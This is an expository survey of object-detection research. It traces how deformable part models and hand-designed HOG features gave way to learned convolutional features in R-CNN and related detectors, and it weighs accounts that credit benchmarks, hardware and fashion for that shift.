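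Parikh and Zitnick ran that experiment in *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011). They divided a person detector into four stages: extracting features, detecting parts, scoring the arrangement of the parts, and using context and removing duplicate detections. They had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, perform various combinations of these stages. The test set contained 100 photographs from PASCAL, showing 139 people, and 50 from INRIA, an easier collection, showing 132 people. They rescaled the photographs to give all faces a standard size, which kept the number of judgements manageable. Without human help, the detector had an AP of 46 on the PASCAL photographs and 71 on the INRIA photographs.

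To detect parts, ten workers viewed each small patch on its own and labelled it as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another part of a person, or no person. To test spatial reasoning separately, the researchers replaced the detected parts with coloured blobs, such as red for heads and blue for torsos. Workers saw some examples and then judged whether the blobs in a window formed a person. Either people or a machine could detect the parts, and a program could also score their arrangement with a spring model.

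Average precision (AP) on PASCAL rose by as much as 24 points when people, rather than the machine, detected the parts, and by up to 15 when people used context and removed duplicate detections. Having people judge how the parts were arranged made no consistent difference, whether people or the machine had found them. For this task, then, a simple spring model of the arrangement did about as well as human knowledge of bodies, and richer rules about arrangement would probably have gained little.

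The 24 points are harder to interpret because a person who recognises an elbow in a grey patch uses human vision for both the features and the decision, and Parikh and Zitnick had no way to extract the features alone. They found that workers performed much worse when they saw only edge strengths adjusted for contrast, especially on PASCAL, while losing colour or resolution made little difference. That suggests the features were part of the problem.

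The experiment also treated parts and their arrangement as separate stages, although the DPM learns them together. Parikh and Zitnick noted that the arrangement could matter more when part detectors are weaker. Workers who saw the whole photograph did better than any combination of human and machine stages, so human vision may not be divided into these stages.

If arrangement matters so little, the parts could be fixed in place. Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) tried this in *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, while also improving the mixture. They grouped the training examples by appearance into 15 clusters, with one component for each, whereas the standard DPM had six components per category, based on box proportions and mirror images. To remove deformation without losing detail, they replaced the movable parts with one rigid template at the parts' finer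 resolution.

| mAP on PASCAL 2007 | Movable parts | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard components | 32.3 | 27.3 |
| 15 appearance clusters | 34.6 | 30.9 |

The rigid model with better clusters came within 1.4 points of the original DPM. It was simpler, matching 30 templates instead of 54 and using only one latent variable per example, the choice of cluster. Divvala and colleagues concluded that the usual ranking of the DPM's ideas by importance, with deformable parts first and multiple components last, might be backwards.

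That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. Movable parts added 5.0 points with the old components and still added 3.7 with the new ones. The new components added 2.3 points with movable parts and 3.6 without. The comparison understates the value of components, because the baseline already had six, but it still shows that movable parts helped, and that movable parts and a good mixture of components can partly replace each other.

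The relative benefit of deformable parts and multiple templates also depended on the category. Deformation helped with people and sofas, but the rigid clusters matched the original DPM on potted plants, televisions and trains. Felzenszwalb and colleagues had found a similar contrast on PASCAL 2006. For cars, a second template raised AP from 48 to 58, while adding parts to a single template raised it to 55. For people, a second template did not improve AP, but adding parts raised it from 24 to 38.

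The case for parts was even weaker in pedestrian detection. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 40 detectors on the Caltech benchmark of street scenes filmed from a car. Detectors with one rigid template and no parts consistently beat the DPM and its variants. The review found no clear evidence that pedestrian detectors needed parts, except to handle occlusion. However, pedestrians are mostly upright, so movable parts are less useful for detecting them than for detecting the people in PASCAL photographs.

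### Ten times as much data

A mixture of rigid templates can in principle cover any variety of shapes if it has enough templates and enough examples of each. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (this is Xiangxin Zhu, not Song-Chun Zhu of the And-Or graph). They collected about 81,000 labelled objects in 11 PASCAL categories, compared with about 6,200 in the 2010 benchmark. They copied the benchmark's method of picking photographs from Flickr, and closely checked the horses for differences from the benchmark in pose, occlusion and labelling quality.

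At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse. One cause was the constant C, which sets how heavily the SVM penalizes training errors. Its best value depends on the number of examples, but most public detectors left it fixed. Another cause was unusual examples, which can spoil a template. A template trained only on frontal faces made 470 errors on a training set that included all views, while one trained on the whole set made 900. An SVM's penalty grows without limit as an example's score gets worse, so a few examples that the template cannot fit can pull it away from the typical ones.

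After Zhu and colleagues corrected for these problems, accuracy rose with more data but soon levelled off, at about ten templates and 100 examples per template. Gains then became so slow that even motorbikes, the fastest-improving category, would have needed about 10¹² examples to reach an AP of 95. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it rules out fixing these models with a few thousand more photographs. Mixtures of DPMs also levelled off with the data available.

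The study then asked whether the levelling off was due to HOG or to the way the models used it. Once the positions z of a DPM's parts are fixed, its filters add up to one large rigid template, w(z), and the deformation costs add up to a constant, b(z). The DPM's score for an image I is therefore

S(I) = max over z of [ w(z) · φ(I) + b(z) ],

where φ(I) stands for the HOG features. This is the score of a mixture of rigid templates, one for each of about 10²⁰ possible placements. A DPM has two advantages over an ordinary mixture. Its templates share their part filters, so each example helps to train many templates, and it can use arrangements that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Zhu and colleagues built a model that shares filters but allows only the arrangements found in the training images.

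They compared the models on faces, for which they also had a DPM trained on hand-labelled landmarks such as the corners of the eyes.

| Face detector, all using HOG | AP |
|---|---|
| Mixture of rigid templates | 76 |
| Latent parts, arrangements seen in training only | 78.5 |
| Latent parts, new arrangements allowed | 79 |
| Labelled parts, arrangements seen in training only | 85 |
| Labelled parts, new arrangements allowed | 91 |

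When the parts were latent, most of the small gain came from sharing filters. On buses, for example, the rigid mixture scored 56, the model restricted to known arrangements scored 64, and the DPM scored 63. When the parts were labelled, sharing filters raised the score for faces by 9 points, and allowing new arrangements raised it by another 6. The best model needed fewer than 200 training faces, while the rigid mixture had used 900.

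This is good evidence for the central promise of compositional models, that reusable parts let a system learn from few examples and recognise new combinations. It also makes the 2010 explanation plausible again. With the same features, a DPM that had to guess its parts scored 12 points lower than one whose parts people had labelled. Girshick and Malik had shown that two ways of guessing were equally good, but on faces at least, this kind of guessing seems to have made models much less accurate than they could have been.

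Some of the 12 points come from how the models connected their parts. The labelled model used a tree that followed the contours of the face, while the latent one connected every part to a single root, and trees work better even when the labels are the same. Faces are also unusually regular. Zhu and colleagues did not run the labelled comparison on PASCAL categories, and it is unclear which landmarks one would label on some objects, such as sofas.

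### What HOG threw away

In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) wrote that "the features are to blame" for the detectors' most confident mistakes. They turned HOG features back into pictures so that people could see what information the features preserve.

Many different images produce nearly the same HOG features, so an image cannot be recovered exactly from its features. Vondrick and colleagues learned two matched dictionaries from about a million image patches, one containing small pieces of image and the other the corresponding pieces of HOG. To reconstruct an image, their program expresses the features as a weighted sum of a few HOG pieces, then adds up the matching image pieces with the same weights, which produces a blurred grey picture.

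Vondrick and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the HOG features of the DPM's confident false alarms. In one photograph, the car detector had picked out a patch of water that looks nothing like a car, but the picture reconstructed from its features does look like one. The same was true of cherries that the DPM had detected as a person and a bus it had detected as a chair. The researchers argued that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not remove such errors, because the features of the wrong object and the right one were so similar.

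Some resemblance is unavoidable, because a window can only get a high score from a HOG template by having similar HOG features. In a stronger test, Vondrick and colleagues put people in the detector's place. They took about 5,000 windows per category from the DPM's top detections, roughly a fifth of them correct, and had 25 workers judge the reconstruction of each. The workers tied with the DPM on cars, did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people, and had the clearest advantage on cats. When they saw the original photographs of the chair windows, they judged them almost perfectly. So the pixels contained the information needed to recognise a chair, but the reconstruction lacked much of it.

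HOG may have lacked it too, but that is less certain. The reconstructions lose fine detail, and a much slower method that ran for days recovered more of it. The workers also did worse than the DPM on people, so they were not the ideal learning algorithm that Vondrick and colleagues called them. The researchers attributed this result to a human tendency to see people in abstract shapes. Because the DPM had already selected every window, the test could rank the workers against the DPM but could not measure how many objects either would find in a whole photograph.

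A separate test gives some support to the claim about features. Workers tried to name objects from reconstructions of them and were right 38% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 categories. HOG detectors tended to have a low AP on the same categories that workers found hard, with a rank correlation of 0.77. HOG may preserve some kinds of object better than others, which would explain the correlation, but some categories may simply be harder to recognize.

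Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) were more careful in the journal version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features*. They acknowledged that detectors make many kinds of error and blamed the features for these particular ones. They still judged that the DPM was probably close to the limit of what HOG allows. In the study of training data, published the same year, Carl Vondrick and his co-authors argued that HOG was not yet the limiting factor and that better use of parts would bring larger gains.

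These conclusions conflict more than the experiments do. An AP of 91 on faces shows that HOG contains enough information to detect faces well, but not that it contains enough to tell a chair from part of a bus. Many PASCAL categories were more like chairs than faces.

Results on the pedestrian benchmark also suggest that features mattered. The benchmark measures the miss rate, the percentage of pedestrians a detector fails to find, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. According to Omran and colleagues, an early detector with simple brightness features missed 95%. A detector that used edge directions and colour reduced this to 56%, and a thorough search for the best size of region over which to pool these features brought it to 50%. Training the same kind of detector on Caltech's own images instead of INRIA's reduced it to 35%. Changing the training data therefore helped a great deal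 when the old images differed from the test images, even though ten times more of the same data did little for the templates on PASCAL.

Omran and colleagues also tested their detectors on the training images, and the detectors still missed pedestrians. A model that cannot fit its training images needs better features or a more powerful classifier before it needs more examples.

### Fixed features in every comparison

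These experiments tested hand-written structure less than any other explanation, and none compared rules written by people with rules learned by a program. The closest evidence comes from comparing ways to divide a category into components. Appearance clusters found by a program worked better than the DPM's hand-made rule. When Divvala and colleagues applied the same idea to classifying scenes, categories defined by people scored barely higher than automatic clusters (27.2 versus 27.1). On faces and buses, however, Zhu and colleagues found that grouping by hand improved accuracy by 2% to 5%. The 2011 person grammar had also beaten the ordinary mixture, so the problem with its hand-written rules was the work of writing them and their limited coverage, more than their accuracy.

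Of the four explanations, weak features have the best support for PASCAL, followed by the difficulty of training. Too few examples is a poor explanation for models of this kind. But these explanations are not really independent, because the features in the PASCAL experiments stayed fixed however much data there was. The levelling off in performance that Zhu and colleagues measured is therefore weak evidence about systems that can use extra data to improve their features. They also warned that other architectures, including deep networks, might depend on data differently.

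The same limit applies to joint training, which adjusted every parameter of the DPM except the features. Parikh and Zitnick could replace HOG only with human vision, which depends on a lifetime of learning. Vondrick and colleagues showed that HOG lost useful information, but they could not show that any available alternative would keep it.

Researchers in 2012 could reasonably disagree about whether to work on features or structure. Even in 2014, Omran and colleagues saw no clear evidence that deep networks learned good features from pedestrian images alone. Most of the successful networks started with hand-designed edge and colour features, or with filters already set to respond to edges, and modelled parts, occlusion and context. These networks were about as accurate as the best DPM variants. Nobody had yet reported a result on the pedestrian benchmark using features learned from ImageNet.

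## How did convolutional networks overtake them, and what became of explicit parts?

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, used no hand-designed features. Its input was the colour of each pixel, and it learned everything else from the contest's labelled photographs. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. Each program could suggest five categories per picture, and it made an error if the right one was missing. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. These figures come from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper.

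### From pixels to categories

AlexNet has eight layers of learned weights, and the first five are convolutional. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the picture. Each response is a dot product, as with a HOG template, but the weights apply directly to the pixels. The network then sets negative responses to zero. After some layers it also applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so a feature can move slightly without changing the result. The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit combines all the outputs of the previous layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

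Training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output. The program then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. A mistake in recognizing a dog can therefore change even the filters in the first layer.

With 60 million weights, the network could easily have memorised its training pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced this risk by using random crops and mirror images of the pictures, and by dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They also found that removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the network less accurate, although each held at most 1% of the weights.

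The prologue's general lesson for complicated tasks with many noisy cues is that "with enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming". In 2012 it was not yet clear that this applied to detection.

### Would it work for detection?

The schedule for the ImageNet contest's workshop set aside half an hour for discussion after the SuperVision team's talk. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, by Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, reports that researchers at the workshop argued vigorously about what the team's result meant. They mainly debated whether success at classifying whole images would carry over to detecting objects on PASCAL VOC.

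There were good reasons to doubt that convolutional networks would work well for object detection. Sliding AlexNet over an image like a HOG template would have placed boxes imprecisely, because units high in the network are 32 image pixels apart and each depends on a patch 195 pixels wide. PASCAL also had far too few labelled objects to train AlexNet's 60 million weights. A network by Szegedy and colleagues that predicted object locations directly reached an mAP of 30.5 on PASCAL 2007, below the DPM's 33.7.

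A more successful system appeared in November 2013. It came from a group at Berkeley that included Ross Girshick, who had worked on both the DPM and the 2011 person grammar. Their detector, R-CNN (regions with CNN features), works in four steps:

1. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object of any kind.
2. R-CNN takes the box around each region, with a little of its surroundings, and stretches or squashes it to the fixed size that AlexNet requires.
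3. The network converts the contents of the box into a list of 4,096 numbers, taken from the layer just before the one that names categories.
4. A linear SVM for each category scores this list with a dot product. The program then removes duplicate detections, as a DPM does.

An optional last step adjusts the edges of each box, an idea that Girshick and colleagues took from the DPM.

The researchers dealt with the shortage of labelled objects by training the network in two stages. They first trained it to classify ImageNet photographs, whose labels contain no boxes. They then replaced the output layer with one for PASCAL's 20 categories plus background, and continued training on boxes from PASCAL photographs. This second stage, known as fine-tuning, used a tenth of the original learning rate to avoid destroying what the network had already learned. Finally, they trained the SVMs using hard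 negatives, as for a DPM. The region proposals, the network and the SVMs each came from a separate procedure, so R-CNN was not trained end to end.

The leading detector was still a part-based model. *Bottom-up Segmentation for Top-down Detection* (Fidler, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2013) had extended the DPM with the output of a separate program that divides an image into segments likely to be objects. The resulting model, SegDPM, lets each candidate box select a segment and scores the box higher if it fits the segment tightly. With another program that predicts which categories are in the image, SegDPM scored 40.4 on PASCAL 2010, where the best earlier system had scored 36.8.

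| System | Boxes considered | Features | mAP on PASCAL 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPM | All positions | HOG | 33.4 |
| UVA | Selective search | Hand-designed | 35.1 |
| SegDPM | All positions | HOG and segments | 40.4 |
| R-CNN | Selective search | Learned | 50.2 |
| R-CNN with adjusted boxes | Selective search | Learned | 53.7 |

On PASCAL 2007, R-CNN with adjusted boxes scored 58.5, against 33.7 for the DPM, a large gain on a benchmark where progress had almost stopped. The 2010 results slightly understate R-CNN's gains, because the DPM and SegDPM used other detections in the picture as context and R-CNN did not.

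The gains varied widely by category. On PASCAL 2010, AP rose from 17.8 to 70.0 for dogs and from 27.0 to 69.9 for cats. For buses it rose only from 53.4 to 59.7, and for bottles it hardly changed. HOG templates had already worked fairly well for buses, which are rigid and have strong edges, but much less well for animals that curl up and turn around.

### What made the difference

R-CNN differed from the DPM in the boxes it considered, the features it used and its lack of explicit parts. Comparing it with UVA, a system by Uijlings and colleagues, removes the difference in boxes, because both systems used selective search. UVA described each region with several versions of SIFT, a hand-designed summary of edge directions much like HOG. Its description of a region was about 90 times as long as R-CNN's, and its SVM was non-linear and therefore more flexible. Even so, it scored 35.1, compared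 with 50.2 for R-CNN before box adjustment. Neither selective search nor a better final classifier could have caused this 15-point gap, so the features are the obvious explanation.

However, "learned features" covers both AlexNet's new architecture and its training on over a million labelled photographs outside PASCAL, and the comparison with UVA doesn't separate their effects. Szegedy and colleagues' low score shows that using a deep network was not enough, but their system also located objects differently.

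Learning features was not enough by itself. An earlier variant of the DPM replaced HOG with features based on a learned dictionary of 100 small patterns. On PASCAL 2007 it scored 34.3, about 4 points more than the same researchers' HOG version but only slightly more than the public DPM. The dictionary was a single layer of small patches, while AlexNet stacked several layers and trained them together to recognise objects.

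Girshick and colleagues also measured how much each stage of R-CNN contributed on PASCAL 2007:

| System | mAP on PASCAL 2007 |
|---|---|
| DPM with HOG | 33.7 |
| R-CNN, last convolutional layer, no fine-tuning | 44.2 |
| R-CNN, first fully connected layer, no fine-tuning | 46.2 |
| R-CNN, last convolutional layer, fine-tuned | 47.3 |
| R-CNN, second fully connected layer, fine-tuned | 54.2 |
| The same with adjusted boxes | 58.5 |

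About half of the 25-point advantage over the DPM was there before the network had trained on any PASCAL photographs, when only the SVMs had learned from PASCAL and the features came entirely from ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network on PASCAL raised the best result by 8 points, and adjusting the boxes added about 4 more. Since the DPM already adjusted its boxes, the last gain is little evidence of an advantage specific to networks.

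Fine-tuning improved results from the last convolutional layer's features by only 3 points, but those from the second fully connected layer by more than 9. Girshick and colleagues concluded that the convolutional features were general, and that most of the benefit came from learning new ways to combine them for PASCAL. The convolutional layers contain only 6% of the network's weights, yet their features alone beat the DPM by 10 points.

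Features learned for one task were therefore useful for another, which had been the point in dispute at the workshop and was what supporters of reusable parts had hoped for. A system that had already learned about many kinds of object could learn PASCAL's categories from relatively few examples, without anyone specifying the reusable parts.

The network also did better at detecting partly hidden objects, although handling occlusion had been one of the main arguments for parts. Girshick and colleagues grouped the test objects by how much of them was hidden and scored the detectors using a version of AP adjusted for the number of objects in each group, with a maximum of 1. In the group where each detector did worst, R-CNN with adjusted boxes scored 0.21 and the DPM 0.13. In the group where each did best, they scored 0.73 and 0.34. R-CNN lost a larger share of its accuracy between its best and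 worst groups, so it had not solved occlusion, but the DPM's parts gave it no advantage even in the worst groups. A larger share of R-CNN's false alarms than of the DPM's were badly placed boxes around real objects, and a smaller share were confusions with background or other categories. This fits the earlier finding that HOG made some very different things look alike.

### A DPM is already a network

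R-CNN changed the features and removed the parts at the same time, so its success does not show that parts were useless. A better test is to give a DPM learned features and see whether its parts still help. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) ran this test in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, after showing that DPMs and convolutional networks are more alike than they appear.

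Their argument starts from the fact that, for a given model, a DPM's search of an image always performs the same steps in the same order, so one can "unroll" the search and treat each step as a layer of a network. The first step, which computes the responses of the root filter and part filters at every position, is an ordinary convolutional layer.

The next step finds the best position for each part near its anchor. Suppose f(q) is a part filter's response at position q. Max pooling with a window of k positions on either side gives

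M(p) = max of f(q) over all q from p − k to p + k.

The DPM's distance transform gives

D(p) = max of [ f(q) − d(p − q) ] over all q, where d(r) = ar² + br.

Max pooling and the distance transform are the same operation with different penalties. Max pooling applies no penalty to shifts within its window and excludes any shift beyond it, while the distance transform allows a shift of any size but subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. In the earlier example, the head filter's responses were 0.4, 1.5 and 2.0 at positions 3, 4 and 5. Max pooling around position 3 with one neighbour on each side gives 1.5. The distance transform, with a penalty of half the squared shift, gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. A DPM learns a and b during training, so it learns the shape of the pooling region for each part, whereas AlexNet uses pooling regions fixed in advance.

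The DPM must then add the root response to the parts' contributions. Girshick and colleagues express this sum as a second convolution, with what they call an object-geometry filter. The program stacks the root map and the transformed part maps as channels. The filter is zero except for a single 1 in each channel, at the anchor of the corresponding part. If the head's anchor is two positions to the right of the root, the filter has a 1 at offset 0 in the root channel and at offset 2 in the head channel. Applying it at position 1 adds the root response there to the head's value at position 3, which in the example gives 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0, the same score as before.

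The last layer keeps the score of the best component at each position:

score(s) = max over c of score(c, s),

where c is the component and s the position. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had recently introduced the same operation into neural networks under the name maxout. In a DPM, it chooses between views of the object.

The whole detector is therefore an unusual convolutional network. Training sets its filters and pooling penalties, but a simple rule places the 1s in the object-geometry filter. Girshick and colleagues point out that one could train that filter too. The model could then weight the parts differently or look for one part in several places, and its list of anchors would no longer fully describe the object's layout.

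The construction also works for grammars like the 2011 person grammar, as long as an exact search finishes in a fixed number of steps. It does not work for models whose parts constrain each other in loops, such as And-Or graphs with many relations between parts, like Zhu and Mumford's clocks. Programs have to search these approximately, by repeatedly improving a candidate solution. The simpler part-based models that competed on PASCAL were never sharply distinct from networks mathematically, and the important differences were how many layers each had and which layers training could change.

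### Parts on top of learned features

After writing the DPM as a network, Girshick and colleagues attached it to the convolutional layers of AlexNet. Their detector, DeepPyramid DPM, shrinks the image in steps like the original DPM, but it runs each copy through the five convolutional layers instead of computing HOG. This produces a pyramid of feature maps with 256 channels. They used weights trained on ImageNet, without fine-tuning, and trained the DPM on top with the usual latent SVM.

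They then varied the number of explicit parts:

| Features | Components | Parts per component | mAP on PASCAL 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG | 6 | 0 | 25.2 |
| HOG | 6 | 8 | 33.7 |
| Learned | 3 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Learned | 3 | 4 | 44.2 |
| Learned | 3 | 8 | 44.4 |
| Learned, max-filtered | 3 | 0 | 45.2 |

Adding eight parts improved the HOG detector by 8.5 points but the detector with learned features by only 1.1. The small gain is probably real, since using four parts improved results in 16 of the 20 categories, and a statistical test gave a 1.6% probability of a difference this large arising by chance. But even without parts, using only three root templates per category, the detector with learned features scored almost 10 points higher than the full HOG model.

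The last row in the table suggests why. Girshick and colleagues suspected that some filters in AlexNet's fifth layer already acted as parts, since they responded to features such as cat heads and human faces. If so, the detector only needed to let these parts move a little and learn where they belonged. The researchers therefore replaced each value in the feature maps with the largest value in the surrounding 3×3 block, and trained a root filter on the result. This filter specifies which features should appear where, like an object-geometry filter with learned weights. It beat the version with eight explicit parts, and was faster to train and run.

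So a model without explicit parts could still represent an object as an arrangement of movable pieces. Explicit parts had become largely redundant because the learned features and pooling served much the same purpose. The learned pieces were also shared across all 20 categories, whereas each DPM had learned its own. The drawback was that nobody had defined the pieces, and the root filter could combine all 256 channels at every position.

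Multiple components per category remained useful even with learned features. With max-filtered features, the detector scored 39.9 with one component per category, 45.1 with two and 45.2 with three. The second component, which in grammar terms adds a choice between alternative views, therefore added about 5 points, while dividing objects into parts added very little. Divvala and colleagues had suspected from work with HOG that components mattered more than deformation, and these results are stronger evidence for that view.

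The experiment also suggests that R-CNN succeeded mainly because of its features. With the same kind of features and no fine-tuning, R-CNN scored 44.2. The max-filtered DeepPyramid DPM, which searched all positions instead of using selective search, scored 45.2. R-CNN was better at aeroplanes and cats, and the DPM was better at bottles, chairs and people. Changing how boxes were chosen therefore made little difference on average, while changing the features made a difference of 10 points or more.

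A similar pattern had appeared before anyone used deep features. Fidler and colleagues tested their segmentation features with and without parts on a validation set from PASCAL 2010. With HOG alone, mAP rose from 18.1 for the simple template to 26.6 for the DPM. With segments, parts raised it from 30.8 to 34.7. Some of the first increase may come from the DPM's multiple components. Still, parts seem to have contributed less once a detector had any other good source of information about the object, whether learned or not.

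The DeepPyramid experiment provides only limited evidence about parts in general. It used a single network, and the HOG and learned versions had different numbers of components, although the comparisons within each type of feature are fair. The explicit parts were also rather large. Each cell in the fifth layer depends on a patch 163 pixels wide, and neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so a part of three by three cells could draw on a patch 195 pixels wide. An eye or a wheel would often be much smaller. Explicit parts attached to an earlier layer, where each cell covers less of the image, might have added more.

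The parts were latent too, so the latent SVM had to guess where they were. On faces, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues had found that a HOG detector scored 12 points higher with labelled parts than with guessed ones. The experiment with learned features shows that guessed parts added little, but it did not test how much better parts would have added. The network was also fixed throughout, so its features could not adapt to a model with parts.

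### Training parts and network together

Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2015), in *End-to-End Integration of a Convolution Network...*, removed that last restriction. Their detector similarly places a DPM on top of convolutional layers trained on ImageNet. For each training image, it finds the best positions of the parts, measures the error in the resulting detections, and uses backpropagation to adjust both the DPM and the network.

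They also included non-maximum suppression, the removal of duplicate boxes, in the training. Suppose a detector scores a box around a standing person's upper body higher than a box around the whole person. The program then keeps the wrong box and discards the right one. Ordinary training cannot fix this by treating the upper-body box as a negative example, because such a box is correct in other photographs where a desk hides the legs.

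Wan and colleagues instead compared two sets of detections for the same image. One set, A, is what the detector actually reports after removing duplicates. The other, A′, contains the highest-scoring box among those that overlap at least 70% with each labelled object. If C is the total cost of a set of detections under the current model, the training error is

L = C(A′) − C(A).

This is zero when the two sets are the same. Otherwise, training raises the scores of the boxes in A′ and lowers the scores of those wrongly reported in A. This resembles the weak-label training of the 2011 person grammar, but the corrections now also adjust the features.

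The network was so flexible that it could easily overfit the training examples when each object had a single correct box, so Wan and colleagues averaged the error over neighbouring boxes as well. Earlier researchers had tried something similar with HOG and found no benefit. Wan and colleagues suggested that HOG models had too few parameters to need it.

Their results make it possible to see how much parts helped under each kind of training:

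| mAP on PASCAL 2007 | Standard training | Trained on final detections | Network also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOG, root only | 22.8 | 23.9 | – |
| HOG, root and parts | 30.7 | 33.2 | – |
| Learned, root only | 38.7 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| Learned, root and parts | 40.8 | 43.3 | 46.5 |

Parts again helped much less with learned features, but they still added 2.1 points under standard training, 3.0 when training took account of duplicate removal, and 3.4 when the network was trained too. The gain was largest when the features were adapted, which suggests that adapting them did not make explicit parts unnecessary. However, Wan and colleagues did not test a root-only model with max-filtered features, the version that beat explicit parts in the DeepPyramid experiment. Some of the 3.4 points may come from tolerance to small shifts, which pooling could provide with less computation.

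Joint training improved the model with parts by 3.2 points and the model without them by 2.8. These gains are similar, so there is little sign that parts and learned features needed to adapt to each other. Training one model for all 20 categories raised the score slightly, to 46.9.

R-CNN scored 47.3 when it used only its fine-tuned convolutional layers, so the combined model performed about as well as R-CNN with similar features. The version of R-CNN that also used the fully connected layers scored 54.2. According to Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, the first of these layers can represent a large set of combinations of the features below it. A grammar's rules do roughly the same job, but in the network the combinations are spread over millions of weights. Wan and colleagues thought that a deeper network might bring similar gains to their own model. They did not test this, so it remains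 unclear whether explicit parts would have improved the stronger version of R-CNN.

By then, progress was coming from larger changes to the networks. In ImageNet's 2014 detection contest, a baseline version of R-CNN scored 34.5 mAP, while the winning GoogLeNet team reached 43.9 with an ensemble of network detectors. Selective search was the main hand-designed stage left in R-CNN. *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the missing piece that their 2015 detector, Faster R-CNN, replaced. Faster R-CNN proposes regions with a small network that shares its convolutional layers with the rest of the detector. People still chose reference box shapes and a rule for removing duplicates, but they no longer had to specify how an object divides into parts.

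## How much did benchmarks, hardware and fashion decide the outcome?

The detection experiments suggest a technical explanation: learned features were much better than HOG, and a detector that had them gained little from explicit parts. Sociologists, philosophers and some AI researchers also attribute the outcome to benchmarks that counted only accuracy, available hardware that happened to suit networks, and researchers' tendency to follow fashion. All of these explanations can be true at once, because a method is better only under certain conditions, and people chose those conditions. How much their choices mattered depends on whether part-based models would have won under other conditions that were realistic at the time.

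### A contest on accuracy

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces AI's benchmark competitions back to 1985. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a small budget for speech recognition and little confidence in the field. Allen Sears, a programme manager, proposed giving the grant to the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly from recordings it had never processed. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon, which surprised everyone involved. The statistical model won decisively the next year, and such contests spread to other areas, including vision.

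Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking put accuracy above every other scientific value. Machine-learning papers had often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so make it clear when a method needs few. Tables of final scores largely replaced these curves. That mattered for grammar models, whose builders hoped they would learn from few examples and report, for instance, that a table hid someone's legs. PASCAL's score gave no credit for either ability.

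Koch and Peterson draw on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. The publication rate for deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for older methods stayed flat, so their share of the growing field fell. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers, and "not because of any major intellectual advancement". They point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989.

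The timing weakens the claim about benchmarks. By Koch and Peterson's own account, AI researchers had used benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and decision trees, SVMs, Bayesian models and neural networks all stayed competitive during that time. The DPM also owed much of its standing to winning the PASCAL benchmark twice. Benchmarks made researchers quick to adopt a more accurate method, but they don't explain why networks became more accurate. Koch and Peterson attribute this to networks' greater ability to exploit graphics processors and large datasets. They treat that as a material advantage, but the ability to keep improving with more data is also a technical merit, and detectors built on HOG lacked it.

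Benchmarks better explain why the field gave up readability so easily. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a closely related preprint, describes a feedback loop. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which favors large networks, and these networks are so opaque that researchers have trouble judging them except by benchmarks. Evidence that fields without leaderboards adopted opaque networks just as quickly would count against this account.

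*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) makes the stronger claim that the rise of networks changed what researchers counted as progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won four vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but none had nearly as much effect as the ImageNet result at the end of that September. Dotan and Milli think this was because of ImageNet's size. In 2010 the ImageNet contest had 1,461,406 images and PASCAL only 19,737. When ImageNet first appeared, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories before programs could recognise even one well. After 2012, many researchers assumed that a good method should do well with plenty of data and computing power, the conditions that suit networks best.

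This argument fits image classification better than detection. R-CNN beat the part-based detectors on PASCAL by the measure their builders had used for years, so its win didn't depend on a new standard. However, PASCAL's score didn't account for the million labelled photographs R-CNN had learned its features from. Anyone who saw the need for so much data as a drawback could fairly have called the comparison unequal. Dotan and Milli give a reason to see it that way, which is that collecting data can invade people's privacy. They also argue that expensive computing concentrates power in large companies. That concentration had hardly begun in 2012, when AlexNet trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

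### Chips and code

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is the long neglect of neural networks. The essential algorithms existed by 1989, but ordinary processors ran instructions one after another, while a network needs huge numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), built for games and films, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

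Earlier, the available tools happened to favour symbolic AI over neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked with explicit symbols and rules, which were easy to write in LISP and Prolog, the field's standard programming languages. Hooker adds that most of the specialised AI computers built in the following years also suited logic better than neural networks.

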